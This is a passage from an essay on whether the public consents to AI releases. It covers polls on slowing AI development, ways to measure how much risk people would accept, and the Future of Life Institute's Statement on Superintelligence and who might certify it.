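The exercise is crude because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still accept a well-tested release. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Many also use the technology they worry about. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one adult in four uses a chatbot every day.

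### How much the question matters

The size of the majority depends on the choice people are offered. Verasight gave respondents an argument for each side in *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, it told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause until stronger regulations were in place, and gave no argument against one. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

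| Poll | Choice offered | Favoured caution | Favoured speed or opposed a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down or speed up, with reasons for both | 47% | 24% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause | 67% | 16% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful, or fast enough to beat rivals | About 80% | About 20% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, too slow or about right | 64% | 8% |

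Some of the 20-point gap between the two Verasight polls may reflect a shift in opinion between 2024 and 2025 rather than the difference in wording. The more reliable finding is that no more than a quarter of respondents chose the faster option in any of the four polls.

Two polls found similar shares of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its downsides, but different shares who think the opposite. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in May, found that 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% chose neither. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 34% thought the benefits outweighed the costs and 57% thought the opposite. The polls covered different populations, but a likely reason for the gap is that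 Verasight offered a middle answer and many mild opponents chose it. Under a unanimity rule for releases, those mild opponents would not have consented.

### Thirty-two countries

Opinion outside the United States is often more favorable to AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds that excitement and nervousness about AI products and services are now almost equally common, and often the same people feel both. A New Zealand edition, Ipsos (2026), breaks the answers down by region.

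| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

These figures suggest that a vote of the world's public on AI releases could divide along different lines from countries' commercial interests. North Americans could be among the most reluctant to approve releases, even though many of the leading developers are based there. But being excited about a translation app doesn't mean accepting a model that can attack hospitals. Enthusiasm may also be declining, since in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

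### The missing prices

None of these polls measures how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept for a given benefit, what payment would change their answer, or how many would refuse at any price. A compensation scheme needs these figures, but surveys that ask the public for them are hard to find. The closest is an Ipsos question about environmental costs. On average across 32 countries, 49% thought AI's potential benefits outweighed those costs and 39% disagreed, but the question didn't specify how large the benefits or costs were.

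Economists have tried to calculate the acceptable risk instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much risk of AI destroying humanity a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. Such calculations depend heavily on how much people value extra money when they already have plenty. Suppose a person's life is worth 6 on some scale, and doubling their income would add 0.7. They would accept up to a 10% risk of death for one doubling (0.7/6.7). If every further doubling also adds 0.7, they would accept up to 26% for three doublings. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they would accept up to 17% for three, and no more than 19% for any number.

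These figures are alarmingly high, and probably few people would agree to them if asked. A planner's calculation also gives one acceptable risk for everybody, while the outcome of a consent rule depends on how much people differ.

A survey could measure those differences by describing one release, with its benefits and a stated risk, and offering each respondent a randomly chosen payment. Suppose 40% accepted with no payment, 60% at $1,000, 75% at $10,000 and 85% at $1 million. A two-thirds rule would then require a payment between $1,000 and $10,000 per person, or $8.2 trillion to $82 trillion worldwide. Even $1 million per person would not secure unanimity, because 15% would still refuse.

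Respondents would also have to believe the risk they were told. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to come, so it doesn't represent the public, but its answers suggest that some people may not believe a low figure. If someone who thinks the risk is 50% refuses $1,000 to accept what an interviewer describes as a 1% risk, we can't infer much about how much money they would want for a 1% risk.

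A careful survey would therefore ask people for their own estimate first. It would also present different groups with different levels of risk. If the groups want the same payment for a 1 in 100 chance as for a 1 in 10,000 chance, they are probably reacting to the word "catastrophe" and ignoring the number. Even then the answers would be hypothetical, and Wolfenschiessen's vote suggests that real choices can differ from survey answers.

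### People outside the sample

No sample survey can establish that everyone consents. If a pollster asked 1,000 randomly chosen people whether they accepted a release and all said yes, up to 0.3% of the population could still refuse, at the 95% confidence level. Worldwide, that would be nearly 25 million possible vetoes. Surveys are much better at testing whether a supermajority exists.

These polls also provide little information about small groups in unusual danger. If one American in 300 depends on a hospital with badly outdated software, AP-NORC's sample of 2,140 would contain about seven of them, too few to report separately. American adults are only about 3% of the world's population, so even a perfect American poll would leave out nearly everyone whom an attack by a widely available model could reach. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, warns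 against generalising its findings.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* says the prohibition should last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticises companies for pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

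The proposal would in effect give scientists and the public a veto each, with no development as the default. It covers development as well as release, so people could refuse early. Strictly read, it bars anyone from ending the prohibition before both conditions are met, but doesn't require anyone to end it afterwards.

Neither condition has a numerical threshold. "Broad" can't mean unanimous, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. It most naturally means some kind of supermajority, and experts aren't close to one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction,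 if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Even if "safely" meant only a risk below 10%, which is far too lax a standard, the other 62% would fall short of two-thirds.

The result would also depend on who counts as a scientist. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were least worried about catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers as a whole might therefore vote that superintelligence is safe sooner than safety specialists would. It isn't obvious which group to trust, because studying the risks may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them.

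The Future of Life Institute's description of its own polling suggests what "strong public buy-in" might mean. It commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) dates to 29 September–5 October 2025. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes the 73% who wanted slow, heavily regulated development as "overwhelming" support, so "strong" presumably requires less, perhaps 60% or two-thirds. In the same poll, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Those figures show support for a prohibition, but they don't show how many of its supporters would agree to lift it once scientists were satisfied, which is what the buy-in condition depends on.

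### Who would certify it?

The Statement doesn't specify who decides when its conditions are met, and the policy writer Dean Ball attacked it partly for that reason. The blogger thezvi recounts the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought any workable version would need a global body with largely unchecked power, and didn't see how research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone has proved the technology safe. Max Tegmark, who defended the Statement, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is much easier to put into practice.

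Tegmark is right that people can demand a ban before settling its details. But a ban that can be lifted needs clearer terms than a permanent one, because whoever interprets the conditions for lifting it can end it early or keep it forever. Thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Nobody knows what level the public would accept, because the surveys needed to find out are missing.

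One of thezvi's readers objected that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such conditions. Sweden's nuclear waste repository at Östhammar is a partial counterexample. It passed a safety review and most people polled supported it, but Sweden had a named regulator to judge the safety and a local council that could vote.

Americans agree much more about slowing AI than about who should control it. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a better job on AI. A body chosen by any of these to certify public support would start without the confidence of most of the public.

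Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, has since made a more concrete proposal. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asked every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, with companies guaranteeing that the systems are safe and controllable. A licensing agency could certify the scientific condition, at least for its own country, but it would have no special claim to speak for the public.

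A randomly chosen council might show whether people would accept the release of a particular model. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years, after three months of briefings. Frazier wants them to choose three "constitutions", documents setting out how an AI model should behave, and to make following one of them a condition of federal contracts. The council wouldn't vote on releases, but a similar body could. Unlike people in a telephone poll, its members would hear the evidence on the model before answering. They would need independent teachers, but Frazier would have experts from government and industry prepare the training materials.

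A council of 100 is also small enough for chance to decide close cases. If the threshold is 67 votes and 64% of the public would approve a release after hearing the evidence, a randomly drawn council would still approve it about 30% of the time. With 1,000 members and the same two-thirds threshold, the chance would fall to about 4%, but briefing 1,000 people for three months would cost much more than a poll.
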